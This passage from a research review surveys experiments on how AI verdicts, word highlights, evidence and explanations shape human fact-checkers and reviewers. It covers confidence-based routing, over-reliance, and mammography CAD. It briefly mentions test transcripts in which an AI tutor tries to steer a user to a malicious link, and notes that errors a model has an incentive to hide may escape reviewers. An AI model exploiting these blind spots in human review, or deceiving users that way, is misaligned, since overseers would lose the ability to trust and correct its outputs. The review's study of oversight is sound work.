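Yao (2026) tested calculated attributions more directly in a Leiden University master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*. Seventy people judged 25 short news items as true or fake, first alone and then after seeing one of five displays. Everyone used all five displays over the course of the study. Yao deliberately included many items that the classifier got wrong, 10 of the 25.

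The first display had no AI, and the second showed only the classifier's verdict and score. The third added SHAP marks to every word. In the fourth, people clicked to reveal the 24 strongest marks, three at a time. The fifth was the same as the fourth but added a warning that the model could fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

| Display | Final accuracy | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Agreed with right verdicts | Rise in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
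|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.4% | – | – | 2.2 |
| Verdict only | 70.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% | 5.1 |
| All marks at once | 70.0% | 61.4% | 91.0% | 8.1 |
| Marks revealed in steps | 73.1% | 58.6% | 94.3% | 10.3 |
| Marks in steps, with warning | 71.7% | 52.1% | 87.6% | 4.6 |

Showing all the marks at once made almost no difference to how often people agreed with the classifier, whether it was right or wrong. With beer reviews, by contrast, highlights made people accept more wrong verdicts. But a moderate effect in either direction is still possible here. In the thesis's statistical model, the odds of agreeing with a wrong verdict were 1.04 times as high with all the marks as with the verdict alone, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.50.

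People may have barely used the marks. They spent a median of 4.0 seconds on the display with all the marks, compared with 2.6 seconds on the verdict alone. When the marks were revealed in steps, people spent 7.8 seconds. They also changed fewer of their judgements to match a wrong verdict (22.1% compared with 32.9%), but the difference was inconclusive. If the effect is real, the extra time may explain it just as well as the marks do.

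The warning lowered agreement with both right and wrong verdicts, so it may have made people more willing to reject the AI's verdicts without helping them see which were wrong. None of the planned comparisons between displays was statistically significant. Yao recruited participants largely through personal networks and student communities, and each display had only 140 judgements of wrong verdicts, so the thesis deserves less weight than the larger experiments.

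Still, one item shows the limits of attributions. The classifier labelled a true story about the venom of the blue-ringed octopus as fake. Across all five displays, the share of people who judged the story correctly fell from 67.1% to 44.3%. SHAP marks could show which words had moved the classifier towards "fake", but they gave readers no facts about octopuses to check that label against.

Other kinds of explanation may work better than word attributions. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports two online experiments, one on COVID-19 and one on politics, in which explanations generally helped people detect misinformation. The explanations drew on a story's content and on social information about it, and how well they worked depended on how well the two agreed. The result supports explaining AI verdicts in some form, but it is not evidence that marking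 individual words helps.

### How far the results apply to generated text

These experiments apply most directly when a second model checks the output of the first and gives a verdict such as "this answer is false". The reviewer must then decide whether to believe the verdict, as the participants did. Marks that explain a wrong verdict could make it more convincing, as they did with beer reviews. The results apply less to doubt highlights, which usually appear without a verdict on the whole text.

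Generated text also lacks some of the clues that classifiers use. The deceptive hotel reviews differed in style from the genuine ones, for example by giving fewer details about the hotel's layout. But a language model can write true and false statements in the same fluent style, as in the biography of Madonna with the wrong number of Grammys. A classifier that relies on style has few clues in such text, and marks that explain its verdict would direct readers to words that have no bearing on the facts.

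*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about fake reviews written by AI. Genuine and fake reviews often share the same vocabulary, so the marked words may reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The researchers asked 166 people to rate explanations written by a language model as well as word marks. The written explanations, based on interviews about how people judge reviews, scored higher on qualities such as understandability, trust and persuasiveness. Higher ratings don't show that people would catch more fakes, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict could do harm.

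Today's language models are far more capable than the classifiers in these experiments. Reviewers would gain more by following the verdicts of a more accurate judge, but they would not necessarily get better at catching its remaining mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20 of 1,000 generated answers, and reviewers respond to its verdicts as people with word marks did in the hotel experiment. They would correct about 5 of the 20 mistakes and overrule about 200 of the 980 correct verdicts.

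## Fact-checkers given an AI assistant's verdict, reasoning or evidence

The classifiers in those experiments mostly judged text that people had written. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who checked text from one language model with help from another. The text consisted of 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users' prompts in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

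The researchers then asked 475 online workers without special fact-checking training to judge the same sentences. The workers could search the web, and each sentence received about five ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%), and an AI rater was right on 87.7%.

### What the AI rater produces

The researchers trained the AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on examples of human fact-checking. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, and picks short quotes from the results. It then explains whether the quotes support each claim, and labels the claims and the whole sentence. Software rejects any output whose quotes do not match the search results word for word.

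The table shortens an example from the paper, about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

| Part of the output | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Links and short extracts for "strawberries good source of vitamin C" and a second query |
| Evidence | Quote 1: fresh strawberries generally have 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. Quote 2: adults need 40 mg a day. Quote 3: raw strawberries have 58.8 mg per 100 g. |
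| Reasoning | Adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg, so they are a good source. |
| Label | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

The conclusion is probably right, but the reasoning uses the 58.8 mg figure and omits the lower range in the first quote. At 5 mg per 100 g, a serving that size would provide only an eighth of an adult's daily need. A reader can notice the conflict by reading the quotes, but neither the label nor the summary gives any reason to suspect it.

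### Sending only the uncertain sentences to people

Because the AI rater was more accurate than people overall, asking people to check everything would have lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues instead used confidence-based routing, which asks people only about the sentences where the AI is unsure:

1. The AI rater checks the sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of the outputs pass the format check.
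2. The most common label among those outputs becomes the AI's label, and the share of outputs that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence.
3. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's label stands.
4. Otherwise, the majority vote of the human raters decides.

If 21 of 33 outputs label a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.64 and the AI's label stands. With only 20, the confidence is 0.61 and people decide the label.

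People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences this rule sent them, while the AI was right on 60.5% of the same sentences. The next table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of correct labels.

| Sentences | AI alone | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 with confidence above 0.62 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less | 169 | 200 |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,712 (89.3%) |

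Routing therefore corrects about 30 more labels than it makes wrong, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.012). The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high, but a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

The table also shows that, with routing, more than half of the AI's mistakes get no human review. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes are on sentences where it is confident, and human raters never see those sentences, so a better display for raters can't help correct them.

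### Ten displays for the uncertain sentences

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI rater's output could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences. This was difficult because the AI rater was less accurate than the human raters on these sentences. The researchers compared ten separate groups of raters, one without help and nine with different parts of the output. One group saw a "debate", which consisted of an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was inaccurate.

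The paper reports most results as changes in odds, so many of the percentages below are approximate conversions. Every group that saw evidence also saw the search results.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI's label was wrong | Significantly worse than no help when the AI was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 61% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | 61–65% | No |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 61–65% | No |
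| Label | 67–71% | 53–57% | No |
| Label and confidence | about 67% | about 53% | Yes (p = 0.042) |
| Evidence and reasoning | 67–71% | 53–57% | No |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | 67–71% | 53–57% | No |
| Evidence, reasoning and labels | 69.8% | about 42% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Evidence, reasoning, labels and confidence | 67–71% | about 46% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 58% | No |

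Only the evidence display raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). This support is modest because the researchers compared nine displays with the control group, and one such result could arise by chance. A figure caption also gives the control group's accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would make the gain smaller. The harm from showing labels with evidence and reasoning is much better established.

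That harm barely shows in overall accuracy. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and labels were 69.8% accurate, slightly above the control group. When the AI was right, their accuracy was about 88%, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, it was about 42%, compared with 61% for unaided raters. Raters who saw only the evidence were about 80% accurate when the AI was right, and no less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

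If disagreeing with a wrong AI label counts as a detection and disagreeing with a right one as a false alarm, these estimates give a rough d′ of 0.85 for unaided raters, 1.0 for raters shown evidence, reasoning and labels, and 1.2 for raters shown only evidence. The labels mostly made people agree with the AI more often. The quoted evidence seems to have helped people judge the sentence, because the raters shown only evidence never saw the AI's label and could not simply follow it.

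Warnings and a bonus did not prevent the over-reliance. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading and that any labels were predictions that might be wrong. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI had misjudged when offered this bonus (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but raters who saw evidence, reasoning and labels still did far worse than unaided raters with the same bonus (p < 0.001). With the bonus, raters shown evidence no longer did significantly better than unaided raters (72.4% against 68.9%, p = 0.35).

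Every form of help made raters slower. They took longest when shown search results without selected quotes, perhaps because they had more to read, and were barely more accurate than with no help. Selecting useful quotes therefore seems worthwhile, although accuracy did not differ significantly between the search and evidence displays.

### The gain shrinks with practice

The paper's best combined accuracy, 91.3%, came from routing the uncertain sentences to people who saw evidence. Routing them to unaided people gave 89.3%, a significant difference (p = 0.001). But the unaided result came from the first round of ratings, while the result with evidence came from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before. The later round also collected more ratings per sentence, which tends to make a majority vote more accurate.

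In a final round, the researchers tested the displays side by side, using raters from the same experienced pool. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round.

| What raters saw in the final round | Combined accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and labels | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, labels and confidence | 88.9% |

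The advantage of evidence had shrunk to 0.2 points, or about four sentences in 1,918. Practice and extra votes may therefore account for most of the two-point gain in the headline result. The full output now lowered accuracy even on average, from 74.1% to 70.0% for single raters on the uncertain sentences (p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues conclude that the best division of work between people and AI changes over time. Their raters had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so they may have learned to find good sources on their own. Better raters may also have been more likely to return. In either case, a display that helps newcomers may not help experienced fact-checkers, and most of the experiments on marked text lasted a single session.

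### Passages against explanations in an earlier experiment

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast between evidence and conclusions in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They recruited 80 online workers, 16 for each of five displays, and asked each person to judge 20 claims as true or false. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements about Wikipedia articles.

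One group saw only the claims. A second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had retrieved for each claim. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims, and its explanation, which drew on the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

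| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with paragraphs (73%), and people were faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the verdict was wrong, people with explanations did much worse than those with paragraphs. A rough two-sided test based on the published spread of scores gives p ≈ 0.03 for that difference. They also did worse than people who saw only the claim, though that difference is less certain (p ≈ 0.1).

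Adding the explanation to the paragraphs did not make people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The accuracy figures imply a d′ of about 0.9 with or without the explanation, so it mainly made people readier to accept the verdict. It also saved no time, and people who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim. The order in which people see the material might matter, as Tufano and colleagues suggested for code reviews, but Si and colleagues showed everything at once, so they did not test this.

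Showing people explanations for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance but made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could invent support for a false claim. For the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, the refuting explanation correctly ranked him fifth, but the supporting one ranked him third. A reader without the source can do little more than judge which explanation sounds better.

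People who saw only an explanation and rejected a wrong verdict most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. In one example, ChatGPT labeled as false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried. People can catch this kind of error without outside evidence, but a more capable model would probably contradict itself less often and so give readers fewer clues.

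The search system that supplied the paragraphs found all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate when some of it was missing. Assisted participants were also overconfident in their wrong judgements with every display, even when they saw real sources. Their confidence in those judgements averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those now available, and claims that people had written to be deceptive. It also discouraged participants from searching the web, whereas raters in the DeepMind study could look things up. Both studies found the same pattern despite these differences, which is a good reason to believe it.

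### Two suggested answers to harder questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing and assistance on a much wider range of work. Its 1,886 questions covered science, factual research, long stories, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers compared about 420 people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Jain also directed this project, so it isn't fully independent of the DeepMind study.

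Routing hardly improved accuracy. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the majority human answer 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain is about four questions, too few for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did a poor job of identifying those questions. On the deception transcripts, its confidence separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The DeepMind result therefore depended on an AI rater whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well.

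One form of assistance showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The researchers tried this on questions where the AI had low confidence.

| | No help | With the AI's top two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.21) |
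| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The assisted group did about as well as the AI alone, which scored 37.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to people adopting correct suggestions, and they interpret the small gain on the other questions as a sign of over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted a suggestion. They were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions.

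The evidence of over-reliance is weaker than in the other two studies, because people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. They gained less than when it was right, but that difference is uncertain (p ≈ 0.09 in a rough calculation from the published intervals). Showing a second answer may have protected people somewhat, since it was sometimes correct when the first was not. But on some questions, people seemed to settle on the first suggestion and ignore a correct second one. The "no help" group could also search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so they may have seen some AI suggestions too.

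In another form of assistance, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and passed the rest to people. This raised accuracy on questions that required looking up several facts in turn, but the final answer was wrong for all 17 deception transcripts in the test. Directing people to parts of a text can make them miss a problem with the whole. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

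### From sentence labels to marked words

None of the three studies tested whether marking words improves accuracy. Si and colleagues highlighted the claim's keywords in the paragraphs and explanations, and one participant described "summarizing the highlighted areas in the passages". But every group that received help saw these highlights, so their effect is unknown.

The results are still relevant to word marks because an error highlight is a very short verdict. If a detector colours the "20" in "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards", the reader learns that the detector judged the number to be wrong, but not why. The closest display in the DeepMind study was the label without evidence, which brought no significant gain. If a darker shade indicates a more confident detector, the closest display is the label with a confidence score, which made people significantly less accurate when the AI was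 wrong. The evidence display is more like a support highlight that opens the linked passage, because it gives readers something to compare with the sentence.

The comparison is limited because, unlike a label on the whole sentence, a mark on "20" shows the reader which fact to look up. That could save time or reveal an error the reader would otherwise miss. A label of "accurate" also reassures readers explicitly, while unmarked words only imply accuracy. A fairer test would give one group the mark on "20", another a quoted sentence about Madonna's awards, and a third both.

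The participants in these studies also differ from many people who would use such marks. They were online workers, mostly judging subjects they did not know well, and both fact-checking studies used short statements that a web search or an encyclopedia could usually settle. Programmers and translators, by contrast, usually have evidence of their own that could show a mark is wrong. Jain and colleagues also split their results by whether the AI was right rather than whether the sentence was true, so their figures measure how well people resisted the AI's mistakes, but not what share of false sentences people caught.

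## Why the same kind of mark helps in one experiment and harms in another

No kind of mark has had a consistent effect. In the car search, colours marking uncertainty more than doubled the share of correct choices when the AI was mostly wrong. But people who saw such colours on medical answers rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones. Links to a source helped readers of medical notes but hurt students checking arithmetic. The table compares the main results.

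| Experiment | What was marked | Who reviewed, and what they could check | Errors caught: without / with marks | Confidence or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarti and colleagues | Doubtful words in a translation | Translators, against the source text | 44% / 60% | Most said the marks had not influenced them |
| Ki and colleagues | Suspected errors in Spanish | English speakers who knew little or no Spanish | 47% / 54% | Kept 69% of their mistaken approvals |
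| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Code tokens likely to need editing | Programmers, with unit tests | Tests passed: 38% / 50% | Several took unmarked code to be correct |
| Tufano and colleagues | Lines of code, with AI comments | Developers, by reading the code | 50% / 50% | Confidence 3.5 / 3.7 out of 5 |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Doubtful numbers | People choosing a car, by asking again | 26% / 58% | Rated reliability 4.1 / 4.0 out of 5 |
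| Villavicencio and colleagues | Doubtful words in medical answers | People with linked sources and the web | 48% / 43% | Agreement with the AI 67% / 73% |
| Bo and colleagues | Doubtful words in advice on logic questions | People without outside sources | 44% / 62% | Followed right advice 66% / 52% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Facts copied from the question | Students, against the question, in two minutes | 72% / 55% | Accepted right answers 79% / 85% |
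| *Traceable Text* | Phrases linked to a medical note | Readers, against the note | 12.5% / 70% | Confidence about the same |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Numbers linked to a table | Readers, against the table | No difference | Confidence 5% higher |
| Bansal and colleagues | Words behind a verdict on a beer review | Readers, against the review | Fewer with marks | Accepted more verdicts |
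| Yao | Words behind a verdict on a news item | Readers, from what they already knew | 39% / 39% | Confidence rose by 5 / 8 points out of 100 |
| Jain and colleagues | Whole sentences, with a label, evidence and reasoning | Online workers, with the web | 61% / about 42% | Accuracy when the AI was right 71% / 88% |

The experiments in the table are only roughly comparable. Translators have to correct an error to catch it, while people reading medical answers only have to reject the AI's conclusion. In the experiments by Bansal and Yao, people who were shown no marks still saw the classifier's prediction.

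### A break-even point for marks

A small model helps to explain the differences. Let r be the share of real errors that the marks cover. Reviewers catch a share h of the marked errors and a share m of the unmarked ones. Without any marks, they would catch a share b of all errors. Then

catch rate with marks = r × h + (1 − r) × m

If h is larger than m, marks raise the catch rate only when

r > (b − m) ÷ (h − m)

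Suppose people catch 60% of errors without marks. With marks, they catch 85% of the marked errors but only 40% of the unmarked ones, because they read the unmarked text less carefully. Marks then help overall only if the detector marks more than about 44% of errors (0.20 ÷ 0.45). If it marks 75%, people catch 74% of all errors. But if it marks only 10% of some class of errors, people catch about 45% of that class, compared with 60% without marks.

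These values of b, h and m are illustrative assumptions. If people read unmarked text as carefully as before, m equals b and the threshold is zero, so even a weak detector helps. If people catch no more of the marked errors than they would have caught without the marks, no detector can help.

The formula also assumes that marked and unmarked errors are equally hard to find without marks. They often aren't, because a detector tends to mark the obvious ones. It is then safer to compare each group with its own baseline:

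r × (gain on marked errors) > (1 − r) × (loss on unmarked errors)

Neither version accounts for false alarms. A designer can increase r by lowering the detector's threshold, but the detector will then also mark more correct words. Reviewers may start to ignore the marks, which lowers h. The best threshold may also depend on the reviewer. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) point out that research shows an alerting tool's effect on people's errors varies, yet many researchers assume each tool has a single ideal threshold. They investigated whether people make better decisions when the threshold matches their ability and the difficulty of the task.

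### Which quantities the experiments measured

Most of the experiments measured b, the catch rate without marks. Few reported h and m separately, because that requires counting marked and unmarked errors in the same texts.

The doubt highlights in QE4PE give a nearly direct measurement of h. They covered all 13 planted errors, so r was 1, and the 60% correction rate is h for those errors. According to Sarti and colleagues, the other two displays mostly marked more than 62% of the planted errors. Editors with XCOMET's marks also corrected 60%. If they caught marked errors at the same rate as the editors with doubt highlights, they must have caught about 60% of the unmarked ones too, which is more than the 44% that editors caught with no marks at all. That would mean they did not neglect unmarked text. But the numbers are small, and only half of XCOMET's users removed the phrase it missed,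 which suggests some neglect.

The code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues falls almost exactly on the break-even point. GPT-4 listed 42% of the planted defects. If reviewers kept all of those and found one in seven of the rest, the break-even point is (0.50 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.14), or 0.42. The calculation is partly circular, since the "one in seven" comes from the same result, but it shows how a less thorough search can offset the benefit of a useful list.

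For support highlights, r is better understood as the share of errors that a reader can find by following the links. It was high in *Traceable Text*, where the questions were about contradictions with the linked note. It was probably low in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, because links cannot reveal faulty reasoning. In the basketball summaries, readers could find every planted error by following the links, so the problem there was h rather than r.

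### Errors that a checker misses

The clearest everyday evidence on m comes from spelling and grammar checkers. In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta and colleagues had 65 students edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 of them with the checker on. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged as errors.

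With the checker on, students corrected more of the errors it flagged in the letter, and those with low verbal test scores caught up with those who had high scores. But the high scorers left uncorrected nearly twice as many of the errors it missed as they did with the checker off, and they did no better on these errors than the low scorers. Both groups also spoiled more of the correct passages by following the checker's bad advice.

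Early figures in the San Mateo Daily Journal suggest that the checker did more harm than good overall, though they do not separate the kinds of error. Students with high scores averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The letter was an unusually hard test, because the checker missed half the real errors and gave as many false warnings as correct ones.

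### Cancers without a mark

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in radiology. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a breast X-ray that may show cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD, and CAD did not significantly change how many of the cancer cases they recalled.

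The trial included few cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the tool had correctly marked only ten of those. Twenty readers judged the cases with CAD, and 19 others later judged them without it.

| Cancers | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD |
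|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| No marks at all (9) | 46% | 21% |
| All 30 | 68% | 52% |

The fall on correctly marked cancers was not significant, but the other two falls were. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, but the overall difference remained significant when the researchers left them out (73% without CAD and 61% with it).

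These figures show why each group of errors needs its own baseline. With b = 0.68, h = 0.81 and m = 0.39, the simple formula suggests that CAD would help if it marked more than about 69% of cancers. But readers working without CAD caught 90% of the cancers that it marked correctly, so the marks brought no gain to offset the losses elsewhere.

Readers with CAD also cleared slightly more of the healthy patients (90% against 86%), so part of the difference is a shift in response bias. Signal detection formulas applied to the averages give a criterion of 0.62 with CAD and 0.31 without it. Sensitivity also appears lower with CAD (d′ of 1.33 against 1.55).

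The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers planned the group without CAD only after seeing the poor results of the group that had it, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD had all taken part in the earlier trial, where the tool missed at most about a third of the cancers. This time it missed two thirds, and nobody told them that it would miss more. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. A reader who relies on a tool because of its past record may be slow to notice that it has got worse.

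Later laboratory work supports the finding. *The message matters* summarises several experiments in which people missed a cancer more often when CAD failed to mark it than when they searched without CAD.

### Distraction or reassurance

Marks could lower m by drawing people's eyes away from the rest of the text or image, or by leading people to conclude that whatever is unmarked has passed a check.

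The X-ray results favour reassurance over distraction as the explanation for the harm. Recalls fell by 25 percentage points for cancers on X-rays with no marks and by 13 points for cancers marked in the wrong place. If marks mainly distracted readers, the larger fall should have come with the misplaced marks. The comparison is uncertain because the cancers in the two groups differed in difficulty.

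Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, avoided that problem by inserting the same few cancers into randomly chosen X-rays. Her participants were students without medical training, and only one image in ten contained a cancer. In her first experiment, they missed the most cancers when an image had no mark, fewer when the mark was in the wrong place, and fewest when it was correct. A mark in the wrong place may at least prompt people to look more closely at the image.

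People may also see a problem and then dismiss it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* distinguishes searching for a suspicious mass from deciding what it is. In one of its experiments, people more often mistook a cancer for a harmless mass when a mark was in the wrong place. The paper notes that this effect has not appeared in every experiment from the same laboratory. Similarly, a reader of marked text could notice an odd date but decide that it must be fine because it isn't coloured.

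If reassurance is the cause, marks should do less harm when people search before seeing them. Kunar's second experiment showed 20 students the marks either immediately or after an unaided first judgement. They missed fewer cancers when the marks came later, especially when the marks were wrong, and raised no more false alarms. This supports showing marks after a first unaided search, which Tufano and colleagues recommended for code review but did not test.

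Optional marks worked less well. In the first experiment, students could ask for the marks after making their own judgement, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, though their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Showing marks later may also have a drawback. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people covered less of the image on their first search when they knew CAD would follow.

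### Questions that make a decision feel settled

Reassurance can also come from something other than a mark. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that ask clarifying questions before giving a recommendation. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement, such as installation within a week.

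Half of the participants first answered questions about two of the three parts. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. It then followed their preference, but sometimes recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke one requirement, and could ask for changes.

| Where the broken requirement was | Named in the person's request |
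|---|---|
| No questions asked | 38% |
| Questions asked, in a part they had not covered | 37% |
| Questions asked, in a part they had covered | 23% |

The difference between the last two rows is significant (p = 0.019) and is the reverse of what simple neglect would predict. People overlooked more mistakes in the parts of the decision that the questions had drawn attention to. They were about as good at finding mistakes in the other part as people who had answered no questions. The most likely explanation is that people stop checking whatever they believe has been dealt with. In marked text, that could be the uncoloured words or the green ones.

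The questions may not be the whole cause. The parts that people had been asked about also followed their stated preferences, which could have made those paragraphs more appealing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two effects. People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant, so a general questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change.

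People also did not always fix the errors they noticed. At the end, the researchers explained each broken requirement and asked whether people had noticed it. When people said they had, they had still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. A low h can therefore mean that people saw an error but did not fix it.

### How many errors current detectors mark

Huang and Lane (2026) estimate r in *SHAM-Bench*. They combined nine sets of AI-written text in which people had marked the unsupported phrases. The 6,461 examples include summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions. The most consistent detector was GPT-5-mini, prompted to compare each text with reference material and reason before answering.

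The detector marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 unsupported phrases, or 74.9%. With the assumed values of b, h and m, that is well above the break-even point. The true figure may be higher, because another model, GPT-5.4, classified 64% of the misses as mistakes in the human labels. Leaving out those misses gives an r of about 89%. But no expert checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and the phrases the detector marked had no similar review, so 89% is probably too high.

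Average recall also hides large differences between kinds of text. GPT-5-mini's token-level recall ranged from 94% on a set of short factual answers to 36% on FaithBench, a set of summaries by recent models. These figures are only a rough guide to r, because they seem to be averages that include texts with no labelled errors, where the score depends on whether the detector leaves the text unmarked. Still, with a gap this large, the same detector could be above the break-even point for one kind of text and below it for another.

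Training a detector on one collection makes this problem worse. A detector trained on RAGTruth reached an F1 of 0.84 on summaries from that collection but 0.32 on FaithBench. A company that tested it only on RAGTruth summaries would greatly overestimate how much it would help reviewers with new ones.

Apart from those with doubtful labels, most of the misses were subtle errors, where the text stretched a narrow finding into a general one, added a plausible detail, or attributed a fact to the wrong source. People may easily overlook such errors too, and errors that a model has an incentive to hide could be even harder to catch. In mammography, CAD also did worse on the cases that people found difficult. In the British trial, it marked 37 of the 45 cancers that readers found relatively easy, but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. An r of 82% on easy errors helps little if people would have caught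 most of them anyway.

### The cost of checking

Another explanation starts from effort. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people weigh the benefit of checking AI advice against the trouble it takes, and that over-reliance falls when checking becomes more worthwhile. In its simplest form, a reader checks a passage when

(believed chance of an error) × (harm from missing it) > (effort of checking)

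An error highlight makes readers think the marked words are more likely to be wrong, and may make them think the other words are less likely to be. A source link makes checking easier. This fits the weak result for coloured Spanish words, which readers had no way to check, and the better result in the car search, where they could ask again.

A pilot for the clarifying-question experiment also fits this explanation. Six of 21 people noticed that the answer broke a requirement, which they could see by comparing it with the instructions beside it. Only one found a factual error, which required opening a source.

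But effort does not explain everything. Double pay did not prevent over-reliance in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, links made it almost effortless for students to check the copied facts, but not the reasoning. The relevant effort is that of checking the part that is wrong.

Time limits are a weaker explanation. They account for much of the result with AI-written code, but in two other cases people stopped early by choice. The students with highlighted facts used less than half of their two minutes on average. People who had answered clarifying questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not, and the only time rule was a 20-second minimum.

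### Why skilled readers may lose more

The share of errors that marks must cover before they help depends on the reader's skill. Suppose that, with marks, every reader catches 85% of marked errors and 40% of unmarked ones. A weak reader who catches 45% of errors without help gains if the marks cover more than about 11% of errors, while a strong reader who catches 70% without help gains only if they cover more than about 67%. A detector that marks half of the errors would then help the weak reader and harm the strong one. The spelling checker had this kind of levelling effect, since the stronger students lost their advantage on the errors it missed.

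In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial and found a similar pattern that the original average had hidden. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones.

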